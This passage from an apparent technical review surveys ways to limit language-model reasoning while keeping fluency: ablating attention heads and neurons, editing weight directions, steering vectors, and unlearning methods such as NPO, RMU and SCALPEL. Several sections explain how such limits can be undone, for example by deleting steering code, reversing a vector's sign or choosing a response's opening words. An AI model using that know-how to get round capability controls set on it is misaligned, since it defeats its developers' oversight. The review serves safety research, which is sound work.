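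They then zeroed the most important heads for all three choices, about 3% of the total, in four models of up to roughly 14 billion parameters. Before the ablation, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the steps right and Llama about 50%. Afterwards, every model's step accuracy was close to zero, while zeroing the same number of random heads lowered it much less. The ablation also reduced accuracy on two established logic benchmarks. Phi-4 fell to 44.6% on a test with two possible answers and 29.2% on a test with three, no better than guessing. The models still wrote in the format of a proof, but the steps no longer made sense.

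Nguyen and colleagues also tested the models' general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. Zeroing the heads for one of the three choices, about 1% of all heads, lowered scores about as much as random ablation, while zeroing all three sets lowered them substantially more. Some of this loss would be acceptable in a limiter, since many of the questions require inference, but the researchers conclude that the models also use these heads to retrieve and apply broad knowledge.

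In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) ran a similar test on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, with school maths word problems. They argue that the model strips away the story, plans which operations to use, fills in the numbers and then calculates. They placed the planning stage in layers 23 to 36 of 80.

To find the heads responsible, Qu and Gomes added a distracting clause to each problem and looked at cases where the model built the clause into its solution. They identified 297 heads in the planning layers, about 6% of the model's heads, that carried information from the clause to the point where the model's reasoning first used it. When they zeroed these heads on ordinary problems that the model had previously solved, accuracy fell to 2%. It stayed at 98% when they zeroed 297 random heads from other layers.

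The wrong answers show which ability the model lost. Two annotators, who did not know which heads were missing, read a sample of 60 failures from each condition. After ablation of the planning heads, the model understood the problem in 91% of the failures but applied the wrong operations or left some out. With random heads ablated, the figure was 10%, and the rest were mostly misreadings and arithmetic slips. In one problem, fog advanced 3 miles every 398 minutes, and the model had to calculate how long it would take to spread across a city 42 miles wide. The ablated model correctly worked out the time per mile, but then claimed that the whole city would also take 398 minutes instead of 5,572.

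This is the strongest evidence among these studies that a fairly small edit can stop a large model from planning a calculation. However, Qu and Gomes took the random heads for their comparison from outside the planning layers, so removing any 297 heads from the middle of the network might do similar damage. They also did not test whether the model could still summarise or translate a letter.

### Directions in the weights

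Heads and neurons are units that engineers designed, and a model's abilities need not line up with them. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, cut along directions that come from the trained weights themselves. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each part detects one pattern in the input, $v_k$, and writes one pattern to the output, $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. The researchers deleted the strongest 1% of these parts in selected layers. For a typical attention head with 128 active directions, that meant removing two parts. They chose the layers from the weights alone, before they measured any effect on behavior.

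The table shows the losses, in percentage points, from editing the attention and feed-forward weights of Llama-3.1-8B together. The control was a random edit matched to the same weights.

| Benchmark | Strongest directions deleted | Random edit |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 32.4 | 2.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 26.0 | 1.9 |
| DROP (reading comprehension with calculation) | 28.7 | 2.4 |
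| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 24.9 | 1.7 |
| MMLU with a written chain of thought | 25.1 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 27.4 | 2.0 |

Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.22, compared with 0.05 for the random edit. On these numbers alone, the edit appears to succeed in greatly reducing reasoning while leaving language modeling almost unchanged.

Performance fell on other tests, however. One long-text test measured coreference, the ability to work out who or what a word such as "it" refers to. Accuracy on this test fell from 73.6% to 61.8%, even when Shihab and colleagues edited only the attention weights that determine which parts of the text each head attends to. The same edit lowered scores by 3.5 points on a test of following instructions and 1.9 points on a test of common sense. They explicitly do not claim that the edit preserves language ability in general.

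The error analysis suggests why coreference suffered. After the edit, the attention heads gave less weight to the relevant words, and the model more often attached a value to the wrong person or object. Summarising a contract, like solving a maths problem, requires keeping track of what belongs to what, so a limiter that worked this way might produce a fluent summary that swaps the parties' obligations.

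The attention edit also left considerable ability intact. When the researchers applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, the model's GSM8K score fell from 79.1% to 55.6%.

### Why perplexity misses lost reasoning

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict from grammar and the nearby words. Suppose 2 tokens in every 100 depend on an inference, and an ablation cuts the model's probability for each from 0.9 to 0.1. The model gets almost every inference wrong, yet its perplexity rises by only 4.5%, for example from 10 to about 10.4.

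A small rise therefore shows that the model can still predict ordinary text, which a developer needs to know, but it does not show that the edit was selective. The damage to coreference in Shihab and colleagues' experiment came with a rise of 0.10, which few people would notice in a table of results.

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found that prediction scores can be misleading even on reasoning text. Mishra pruned attention heads from a 7-billion-parameter model using two rankings of importance. One ranking left the model 20.5 points less accurate at maths than the other, but slightly better at predicting the tokens of correct reasoning. The accuracy gap is uncertain because it comes from only three runs and its confidence interval includes zero. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two measures agreed, as accuracy collapsed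 and prediction loss rose sharply. A limiter is best tested by measuring accuracy on the tasks themselves.

### The case against separable reasoning

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing its less important parts, and Mishra wanted to know which parts to protect so that the model could still reason. A limiter needs to identify the same parts to remove them. Mishra tested four small models, with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K, and found that identifying these parts was unreliable in several ways.

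One problem in ranking attention heads is choosing which tokens to score. A chain of thought usually states the answer before it ends, so the model only has to copy it to produce the final answer. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, pruning with a ranking based on the final-answer tokens reduced accuracy by 27.6 and 32.2 points more than pruning with a ranking based on the reasoning tokens. A developer who used the answer tokens to locate reasoning could ablate the heads that copy the answer instead.

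Ablating single neurons also had effects too small to measure, and the sum of these effects did not predict the effect of ablating the neurons together. Mishra ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons, and in 90% of them the group's effect had the opposite sign from the sum of its members' individual effects. Rankings were reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons or more.

The most direct challenge to a limiter is that the parts of a model used for reasoning may be hard to separate from the rest. Mishra gave each part a "reasoning-specific" score by subtracting its importance for comparable text without reasoning from its importance for reasoning text. For attention heads, the ranking by this score differed from the original ranking, made without the subtraction, by no more than it changed when Mishra recalculated it on other data, so the subtraction had not picked out a distinct set of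 reasoning heads.

Mishra then ablated neurons from both rankings and measured how much worse the model became at predicting reasoning text:

| Share of neurons ablated | Highest reasoning-specific scores | Highest overall importance for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Ablating random groups of neurons raised the loss by at most 0.085. The neurons that looked specific to reasoning therefore mattered, but less than those that ranked highest before the subtraction. Mishra concludes that reasoning depends largely on parts of the model that are important in general.

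In a preliminary probe from the same paper, ablating one randomly chosen attention head from an early layer of a 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 45 points, while two other random heads had almost no effect. A control group of only a few random heads can therefore mislead in either direction. A collapse in accuracy may also mean that the model can no longer write a usable answer. For these reasons, Mishra draws no conclusion from the probe.

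### Can both results be right?

Han and colleagues found that reasoning neurons were largely separate from language neurons, while Mishra could not separate importance for reasoning from general importance. The two experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Han and colleagues | Mishra |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 24 billion to 123 billion | 1.5 billion and 7 billion |
| Reasoning task | Short answers without written steps | Maths problems with a chain of thought |
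| Comparison | Grammar, physical and social tasks | Similar text without the reasoning |
| Unit | Sets of more than 1,000 neurons | Heads and groups of neurons |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Rankings and prediction loss |

Size may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-2's lack of specialised reasoning neurons suggests that the division develops as models become more capable. But among the models that Han and colleagues tested, the larger ones were not more clearly divided than the smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues also found specialised heads in models with as few as 4 billion parameters, close to the sizes that Mishra tested. Settling the question would require testing small and large models of the same family with one method.

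The unit of ablation explains less. Mishra's finding that the effect of ablating a single neuron can't be measured does not invalidate Han and colleagues' ranking of neurons, because they ablated more than a thousand at a time, well above the size at which Mishra's results became reproducible. Their use of counterfactual ablation inflated the damage but did not create the separation, since the ratio stayed at about ten to one with zero or mean ablation.

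The tasks and comparisons probably matter most. Completing "132 - 129 =" has little in common with choosing between "are" and "is", so a model could easily use different neurons for them. Solving a word problem in writing requires reading comprehension, arithmetic, remembering what each number stands for, and writing coherent sentences. Mishra compared this with deliberately similar text, including chains of thought with their contents shuffled. If a model uses many of the same components for both kinds of text, little may be left after the subtraction.

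Mishra's result for attention heads also has two possible explanations. Subtracting a head's importance for ordinary text would leave the ranking unchanged if the heads that matter most for reasoning also matter most for everything else, or if they hardly matter for ordinary text. The second explanation would be better for a limiter. The neuron results favour the first, because the subtraction lowered the ranking of some of the neurons most important for reasoning. A developer would accept a somewhat weaker effect on reasoning if ordinary writing suffered far less, but Mishra measured only the damage to reasoning.

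Specific reasoning skills seem to depend on parts of the model that basic grammar hardly uses, so a developer can damage those skills and still get well-formed sentences. There is much weaker evidence that anyone can remove reasoning in general while keeping the skills that lie between grammar and mathematics, such as following references through a long document. The drops in MMLU and coreference scores were in these intermediate skills. Other methods, such as steering vectors and trained low-rank edits like SCALPEL, do not depend on finding an existing part to delete, but they still have to damage reasoning without damaging the other skills.

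### Removing memorised text

Reasoning may also be the wrong unit to look for. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues instead ranked directions in a model's weights by curvature, meaning how sharply the model's errors increase when the weights are nudged in that direction. Average curvature is high for directions the model uses for many different texts and low for those it uses only for a few memorised passages, because changing the latter makes no difference on most texts.

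Removing the low-curvature directions made the model recite much less memorised text. The model kept its general logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions from a supplied passage, but it got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory. Arithmetic and logic were affected differently here, although in Han and colleagues' experiment both counted as formal reasoning and used overlapping neurons.

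The experiment shows that a developer can remove some of a model's recall and keep its logic. A reasoning limiter needs roughly the reverse, which the experiment suggests is harder. If logic depends on weight directions that many kinds of text share, deleting them is likely to harm ordinary language as well. A limiter tested mainly on arithmetic could also appear to work while leaving the model's logic intact.

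### Planning inside a line of verse

Planning raises the same difficulty, because models sometimes plan when they write ordinary text. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) tested the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The researchers found that internal features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line.

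When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the end of the first line, the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in that word instead. The model was therefore planning, because its early choice of a final word helped determine the words leading up to it.

Nainani and colleagues applied their causal test to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, and found that it improvised on the same poetry task rather than planning ahead. On programming problems it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. A model can evidently write fluent text with less planning, but one that has learned to plan might still write worse after losing that ability.

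To plan a rhyme, a model has to look ahead only about a line, whereas an attack on a computer network might take dozens of steps over many hours. Nobody has shown that the same parts of a model handle both kinds of planning. If they do, ablating the parts used for long-range planning would also affect writing that has to arrive at a particular point, such as verse, a joke or a carefully built argument. The sentences could remain grammatical and the perplexity almost unchanged, so a developer would have to test that kind of writing separately.

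## Experiments that steer a model away from reasoning

Steering shifts a model's activations instead of deleting parts of the model, so a developer can apply it at any strength without retraining and remove it later. Most researchers who have steered models towards less reasoning wanted to cut the cost of long chains of thought rather than make models safer, but their measurements are also relevant to a reasoning limiter.

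### How to make a steering vector

The usual method is difference in means. Researchers collect two sets of inputs that differ in one property, $D_+$ and $D_-$, and record the model's activations at a chosen layer. They average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{h \in D_+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{h \in D_-} h$$

While the model runs, they add a multiple of this vector to its activation $h$:

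$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

A positive $\lambda$ pushes the model towards the property, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes it away.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the first number tracks how much thinking the model is about to do, and the second tracks how formal the question sounds. Two hard questions give (5, 2) and (7, 4), with a mean of (6, 3). Two easy ones give (1, 2) and (3, 2), with a mean of (2, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (4, 1). If a new question gives (5, 3) and the developer sets $\lambda$ to −0.5, the activation becomes (3, 2.5).

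The first number fell as intended, but the second also changed because the hard questions in the sample happened to be more formal. A steering vector captures every difference between the two sets of examples, so choosing them carelessly can change the model's writing as well as its reasoning.

### Steering how long a model thinks

The length of a model's reasoning can be roughly predicted from its activations before the reasoning starts. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations after a model had read a maths question and just before it started thinking. They then used linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict a quantity from activations, to predict the number of thinking tokens. In models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was above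 0.8.

The researchers then looked for a direction that controls this length. They subtracted the mean activation for the easiest maths questions from the mean for each of four harder levels. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, and those for harder questions were longer. The researchers steered with the average of the four at every layer and token. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on a test of predicting a program's output.

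| $\lambda$ | Thinking tokens, GPQA | Accuracy, GPQA | Thinking tokens, program output | Accuracy, program output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 266 | 17.4% | 231 | 52.1% |
| −0.1 | 1,613 | 19.1% | 502 | 58.5% |
| −0.05 | 4,696 | 44.7% | 827 | 68.6% |
| 0 | 5,881 | 55.8% | 1,202 | 79.5% |
| +0.1 | 6,810 | 59.8% | 2,318 | 90.0% |

Subtracting the vector clearly lowers performance, but the remaining performance differs between the two tests. On GPQA, the steered model scored below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four choices, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. On the programs, it did less than a fifth of its usual thinking and still got half of the answers right.

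Models differed widely in how they responded to steering. With $\lambda$ at −0.2, QwQ-32B still wrote about 6,500 thinking tokens per GPQA question, and its accuracy on the program test fell only from 99.1% to 93.7%. A $\lambda$ of only −0.02 lowered a Llama-based model's score on a mathematics competition from 39.0% to 26.7%. The smallest model did better on the program test when it thought less, because its long responses tended to stray from the instructions or run out of space. A developer would have to calibrate the steering strength for each model and check that it limits the model at all.

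Two results support using a limiter. Sheng and colleagues could cut thinking substantially without lowering accuracy on a sample of general-knowledge questions and on the easiest maths problems, so a limited model might still answer simple requests well. The final answers also stayed about the same length, so the models apparently did not move their working into the answer.

### How the vector ends thinking

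Models with a thinking mode write a special token when they finish thinking. Like every token, it gets a score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability. Sheng and colleagues found that subtracting their vector raises this token's logit and changes the logits of randomly chosen tokens much less.

A small change in the probability of stopping can greatly change how long the model reasons, because the model can stop at any token. If the probability were always 0.02%, the model would think for 5,000 tokens on average. Raising the logit by 1.4 would roughly quadruple the probability and cut the average to about 1,250 tokens. In a real model the probability varies from token to token, but the effect compounds in the same way.

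Editing the end token's logit did not reproduce the effect of the vector. When Sheng and colleagues doubled the logit in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, thinking fell from about 3,400 tokens to 1,000, but the answers grew from about 390 to 5,800. The same change made little difference in three larger models. Subtracting their vector also made words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" slightly less likely. They conclude that the vector acts on the model's plan for how long to think, and that the higher chance of stopping results from that plan.

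In *The Halt Vector*, Dylan Jayabahu and Tinuade Adeleke (2026) steered one 7-billion-parameter model much harder. They compared activations from before and after the point in a chain of thought where the model becomes confident of the right answer. Adding the difference pushes the model to stop. The table shows the effect at three layers when the added vector was 25% as large as an average activation.

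| Layer steered, out of 28 | Median thinking tokens | Accuracy on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,746 | 72% |
| 6 | 27 | 0% |
| 18 | 18 | 12% |
| 24 | 3,180 | 61% |

An equally large vector taken from a guessing game did not change output length, so the result depends on the vector's direction.

Milder steering mostly removes redundant text. In the same model, reasoning past the best stopping point made a right answer wrong on 21.0% of problems and corrected a wrong answer on only 5.1%. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) likewise reports that moderate steering changed reasoning length while changing accuracy by about 1%. Developers therefore cannot treat shorter reasoning as evidence that a model is less capable.

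### Steering particular reasoning behaviors

A developer might prefer to suppress the specific behaviors that make long reasoning effective. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) presents vectors for several of these behaviors in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its chains of thought). The behaviors include backtracking (abandoning one approach for another), expressing uncertainty, and testing an idea on an example.

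The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, label the sentences in 500 chains of thought by behavior. For each behavior, they averaged the activations in and just before the sentences with that label, then subtracted the average over all the text to get a vector. On 50 new tasks, adding a behavior's vector made that behavior more common, and subtracting the vector made it less common.

The steering experiments measured how often each behavior appeared, not whether the answers were right. None of them steered deduction, which the paper describes as fundamental to any language model. A limiter would have to suppress deduction too, and models without a thinking mode devoted about as much of their text to it as models with one.

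Suppressing a single behavior seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a preliminary test that suppressed one behavior, checking an answer from several angles. The number of checks per response fell from 13 to 9, and the reasoning became 14% shorter. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, equivalent to one problem in 30.

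Confidence offers an indirect way to control backtracking. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models. They had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 every time it proposed an answer in its chain of thought. They then subtracted the mean activation for low ratings from the mean for high ratings to get a confidence vector.

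Adding this vector from a proposed answer onwards made the models write about 1,300 fewer tokens on average and restate their answer about four fewer times. Steering gently from the start shortened responses by 8.4% to 20.0%, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. The loss was larger on hard problems. One model's score on a 2026 mathematics competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Delaying the steering until the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the early thinking probably matters most.

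Much of the text that steering removed had little effect on the outcome. About 87% of the unsteered chains of thought contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed about eight times on average. A limiter that only stopped this repetition would reduce the compute needed to run the model but leave it almost as capable.

Cheng and colleagues also built a vector from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence vector, but the two were almost perpendicular. So at least two separate directions can influence the same behavior, and suppressing one may leave the other available.

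### Lost ability or lost habit?

A model that has lost an ability needs new training to regain it, but a model that has only stopped using the ability may need just a different prompt or a small software change. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can set the steering strength $\lambda$ to zero recovers the full model. Users of a hosted model can't do that, so for them the control's effectiveness depends on whether the model can still reason while steering is on.

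The experiments on length mostly show that a steered model tends to write less reasoning. A model that stops after 18 tokens has little room to think, so it faces the same limits as a model that writes no steps. But these experiments do not show that it would reason badly if something kept it writing. The researchers did not try to defeat their own steering, for example by splitting a problem into parts that each need little thought.

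He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, came closer to disabling reasoning itself. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They looked for features whose activity changed when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer. They then suppressed the top 25 in Qwen3-4B throughout its response, while still asking it to reason step by step.

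| Benchmark | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step with features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 34.5% | 61.1% | 12.1% |
| Logical deduction | 83.2% | 98.8% | 62.8% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 32.8% | 18.8% | 21.7% |

On the first two benchmarks, suppression lowered accuracy well below the level of a direct answer, although the responses remained about as long as before. If it had only stopped the model from using its written steps, accuracy should have fallen to about that level. Either the suppression damaged computation that direct answers also need, or the model wrote bad steps and then relied on them. Asking for steps did not overcome the suppression. Of these steering experiments, this one comes closest to producing a model that keeps writing at length but reasons badly.

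This work is still far from demonstrating a working limiter. He and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each benchmark, and response length is a weak indicator of whether the text was fluent. The GSM8K result may also exaggerate the damage. With step-by-step prompts, nearly all of the model's GPQA responses were about 510 tokens long, which suggests a cut-off near that point. If the same cut-off applied to GSM8K, where suppressed responses averaged 479 tokens, some may have been cut off before reaching an answer. This problem is less likely to affect the logical deduction result because suppression made those responses shorter.

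The same study also shows that suppressed reasoning can be easy to restore. Llama-3.3-70B got 46.7% of GSM8K problems right when the prompt told it to answer directly. Amplifying a single feature, only while the model produced its first token, raised this to 88.8%. Similar steering made Qwen models reason step by step even though the prompt contained the tag that tells them not to think. The tag had evidently changed the models' default behavior without removing their ability to reason.

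### Reasoning in base models

A base model has finished pretraining but has not been trained further to follow instructions or reason at length. Several experiments suggest that base models already contain much of what long reasoning requires, so a developer may not be able to avoid long reasoning by deploying a base model.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran the base model on text written by the fine-tuned model and used the base model's activations from about a sentence before each change of approach to build a vector for this behavior, called backtracking. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model made it backtrack more, about as much as a vector built from the fine-tuned model's own activations did. The two vectors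 had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model already had an internal signal for something related to backtracking, and fine-tuning apparently caused that signal to trigger backtracking. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models and measured backtracking mainly by counting words such as "wait". The direction was also active in much of the text where no backtracking followed, so they think it is only one part of the mechanism.

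Stronger evidence comes from an attempt to make base models reason without changing their weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid from a base model and a trained reasoning model. The base model wrote the text. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of reasoning step was due, and a steering vector pushed the base model towards that step. Each hybrid used only 5 to 15 such vectors. The researchers then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

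$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning-model accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

Across three maths benchmarks, recovery averaged about 76% for models trained by reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the largest base model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 69.5% alone, 95.5% as a hybrid and 97.2% after full training. Steering affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Random vectors of the same size made the models worse, so the direction of the steering vectors mattered.

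Recovery averaged only 11% for models that had learned by imitating another model's chains of thought. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation also teaches new steps. They acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right vectors for the models trained by imitation. The hybrid also needs a finished reasoning model to determine when to steer, so it does not show that a base model could reach these scores alone.

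Skipping reinforcement learning would withhold less capability than benchmark scores suggest. Some of the missing performance may depend on how an answer opens. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to imitate the effect of reinforcement learning and found that the last-layer vector mainly made opening words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Starting the response with those words, without any steering, recovered about three quarters of that vector's gain, or 10 to 11 points. Any user who can choose the first word of a response could try this.

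### Steering in a deployed model

Steering is convenient for a developer that hosts its own model. It requires no change to the weights, and *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the developer can switch it on and off while the model is in use. A company could therefore run one copy of the model and steer it for everyone except vetted customers. Cheng and colleagues found that steering had a negligible effect on speed.

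Choosing the strength is harder. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), practitioners still find it by ad hoc tuning. Weak steering does nothing, and strong steering degrades the output. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that this degradation occurs because training prepares the later layers for the activations that normally occur, which fill only a small region of the possible space. A small push stays near that region, but a large one produces activations the later layers were not trained to handle. When Cheng and colleagues steered too hard, their models typically wrote degenerate text until they reached the length limit, without giving an answer.

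Steering can damage a model even at a strength chosen to work well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested methods that steer models towards traits such as honesty and compassion. One method steered only when an activation fell on the wrong side of a threshold. For honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary text also fell on the wrong side, so the method steered harmless requests, and the model's score on the MMLU knowledge exam dropped by 16 points. Steering for compassion with the same method did little damage. A reasoning limiter meant only for risky requests could similarly affect harmless ones.

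The quality loss may partly come from steering on the wrong signal. Difference-in-means vectors usually come from text that already shows a behavior. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found that signals from such text predict later behavior poorly. They trained separate probes to predict future behavior, had the model draft several versions of each sentence, and kept the version with the best predicted behavior. This controlled behaviors such as refusal with almost no loss of quality. Nobody has shown that the method can suppress reasoning, and drafting every sentence several times would make the model more expensive to run.

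Users of an open-weight model can delete the steering code. They can also reverse the vector's sign, so publishing a vector that weakens reasoning can give them a way to strengthen it. In Sheng and colleagues' experiment, adding the vector at a strength of 0.15 raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the program test from 79.5% to 93.6%.

A developer could instead try to build the effect into the weights. Jayabahu and Adeleke did this with a low-rank adapter in layers 0 to 18, trained on 24 problems to reproduce the activations that steering would have caused. On five benchmarks, the new model's reasoning was about 24% shorter without any steering code, and its accuracy was roughly the same. Training the adapter only to move activations along the halt direction backfired, because the activations also drifted in other directions. In the worst case, the model wrote 43% more and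 its accuracy on the training problems fell from 81% to 57%.

The researchers wanted a model that stops reasoning once it can answer correctly, so they did not build in the strong version of the steering, which ruins accuracy. If their method also works for the strong version, users of an open-weight model could no longer remove the limit by deleting a line of code, though they could still retrain the model.

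## Unlearning methods applied to skills instead of facts

Unlearning also changes the model's weights. Researchers developed it mainly to remove private data, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge. A few groups have applied it to skills, and others have accidentally damaged a model's reasoning while removing facts.

### The unlearning objective

Most methods train the model on a sum of two losses, which Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write as

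$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The term $\ell_f$ falls as the model loses what is in the forget set, and $\ell_r$ rises if the model gets worse on the retain set or changes its behavior there. $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. Methods differ mainly in their choice of $\ell_f$.

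Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. A language model normally learns by reducing its loss, $\ell = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the gradient-ascent version as the same loss with its sign flipped:

$$\ell_f = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\ell(x; \theta)\right]$$

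At each step, the developer runs the model on some forget text, computes how each weight affects the loss, and adjusts the weights to raise the loss, which makes the text less likely. This process has no natural stopping point, because the loss keeps rising as $p$, the probability the model assigns to the next token of the text, falls toward zero. Cutting $p$ from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the loss from 0.7 to 3.0, and cutting it to 0.0005 raises the loss to 7.6, so training keeps damaging the model long after it has stopped producing the text.

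Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows this down. It treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. If $r$ is the current model's probability for a bad answer divided by the original model's probability for it, the loss is

$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

At the start, $r$ is 1, and NPO pushes the answer's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. The push weakens as $r$ falls. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has become ten times less likely gets 18% of the original push.

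Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations inside the model instead of its output probabilities:

1. Choose a layer and draw a random vector $u$.
2. On forget text, train the model so that its activations at that layer, $M_\theta(x)$, move towards a multiple of $u$.
3. On retain text, train it so that the activations stay close to those of the original model, $M_{\theta_0}(x)$.

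$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left\| M_\theta(x) - c\,u \right\|^2, \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left\| M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_0}(x) \right\|^2$$

After training, the later layers receive roughly the same meaningless vector whenever the model reads forget text.

None of these forget losses specifies what the model should do instead. That may be acceptable when removing a fact, because a garbled answer about a pathogen still withholds the information. But a reasoning limiter has to produce a model that writes fluently and can't follow a long chain of steps. Pushing activations towards a random vector is unlikely to produce such a model.

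### Why a skill is harder to specify

To make a model forget someone's address, a developer can collect the documents that contain it and put nearly everything else in the retain set. Documents that involve reasoning can't be separated this way, and a forget set of 10,000 solved maths problems would miss most of them. Xu and colleagues note that a capability may come from training records that nobody can identify, and that a convenient forget set can omit some of them.

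The retain set causes the opposite problem. Suppose it includes a good summary of the contract in which clause 14 cancels clause 3. To predict that summary, the model has to draw the inference, so the retain loss strengthens an ability that the forget loss is weakening. The developer could remove every text that involves an inference from the retain set, but then little would protect the model's ability to summarise contracts.

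It is also unclear what perfectly unlearning a skill would look like. For training data, the ideal is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, and Xu and colleagues define exact unlearning as matching that model statistically. Nobody can train the equivalent model for reasoning, because so little text is free of it. A developer has to choose benchmarks and hope they represent the skill.

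Narrower skills are easier to unlearn because a dataset can represent them. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model unlearn programming. The researchers prompted the model with exercises from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and used its solutions as the forget set. The retain set was the training problems from GSM8K, a school maths benchmark. Afterwards, the model passed none of the problems in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with 35 times as many test cases, but could still solve maths problems. Earlier work had found that the two skills activate overlapping neurons, so this is good evidence that training can separate related skills. It also shows how much the choice of data matters, since the model lost programming but kept a form of multistep reasoning.

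Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, removed skills without training. They found that questions that need the same skill produce similar activations in the feed-forward layers, so a box drawn in activation space can separate them from other questions. Their better-performing method makes the model abstain when a question's activations fall inside the box. They tested it on maths, Python and reading comprehension in seven languages. For most of these, performance on the target skill fell by more than 80% in relative terms, while performance on other skills and general knowledge fell by less than 10%.

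This method detects questions but leaves the skill in the weights, so anyone who can edit the code can restore the model's use of it. It would also be hard to identify all the questions that need reasoning. A request to summarise a landlord's letter might need several inferences or none, depending on the letter.

*Dissecting Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper that removed programming ability by pruning neurons, raises a doubt about all these results. The pruned model might have lost its understanding of programming, or only its ability to handle prompts formatted like typical programming questions. Either loss could produce a score of zero on MBPP+. The paper also reports that the method works only when a dataset neatly captures the skill, and that it separated skills less well in smaller models.

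### SCALPEL

The closest direct attempt to unlearn reasoning is by Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*. To find out how models store their abilities, they tried to remove 24 abilities one at a time, including several kinds of reasoning.

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a correct answer $y^+$ and a wrong answer $y^-$. One prompt asks what bees make, with "honey" as the correct answer and "milk" as the wrong one. The loss is the gap between their log-probabilities:

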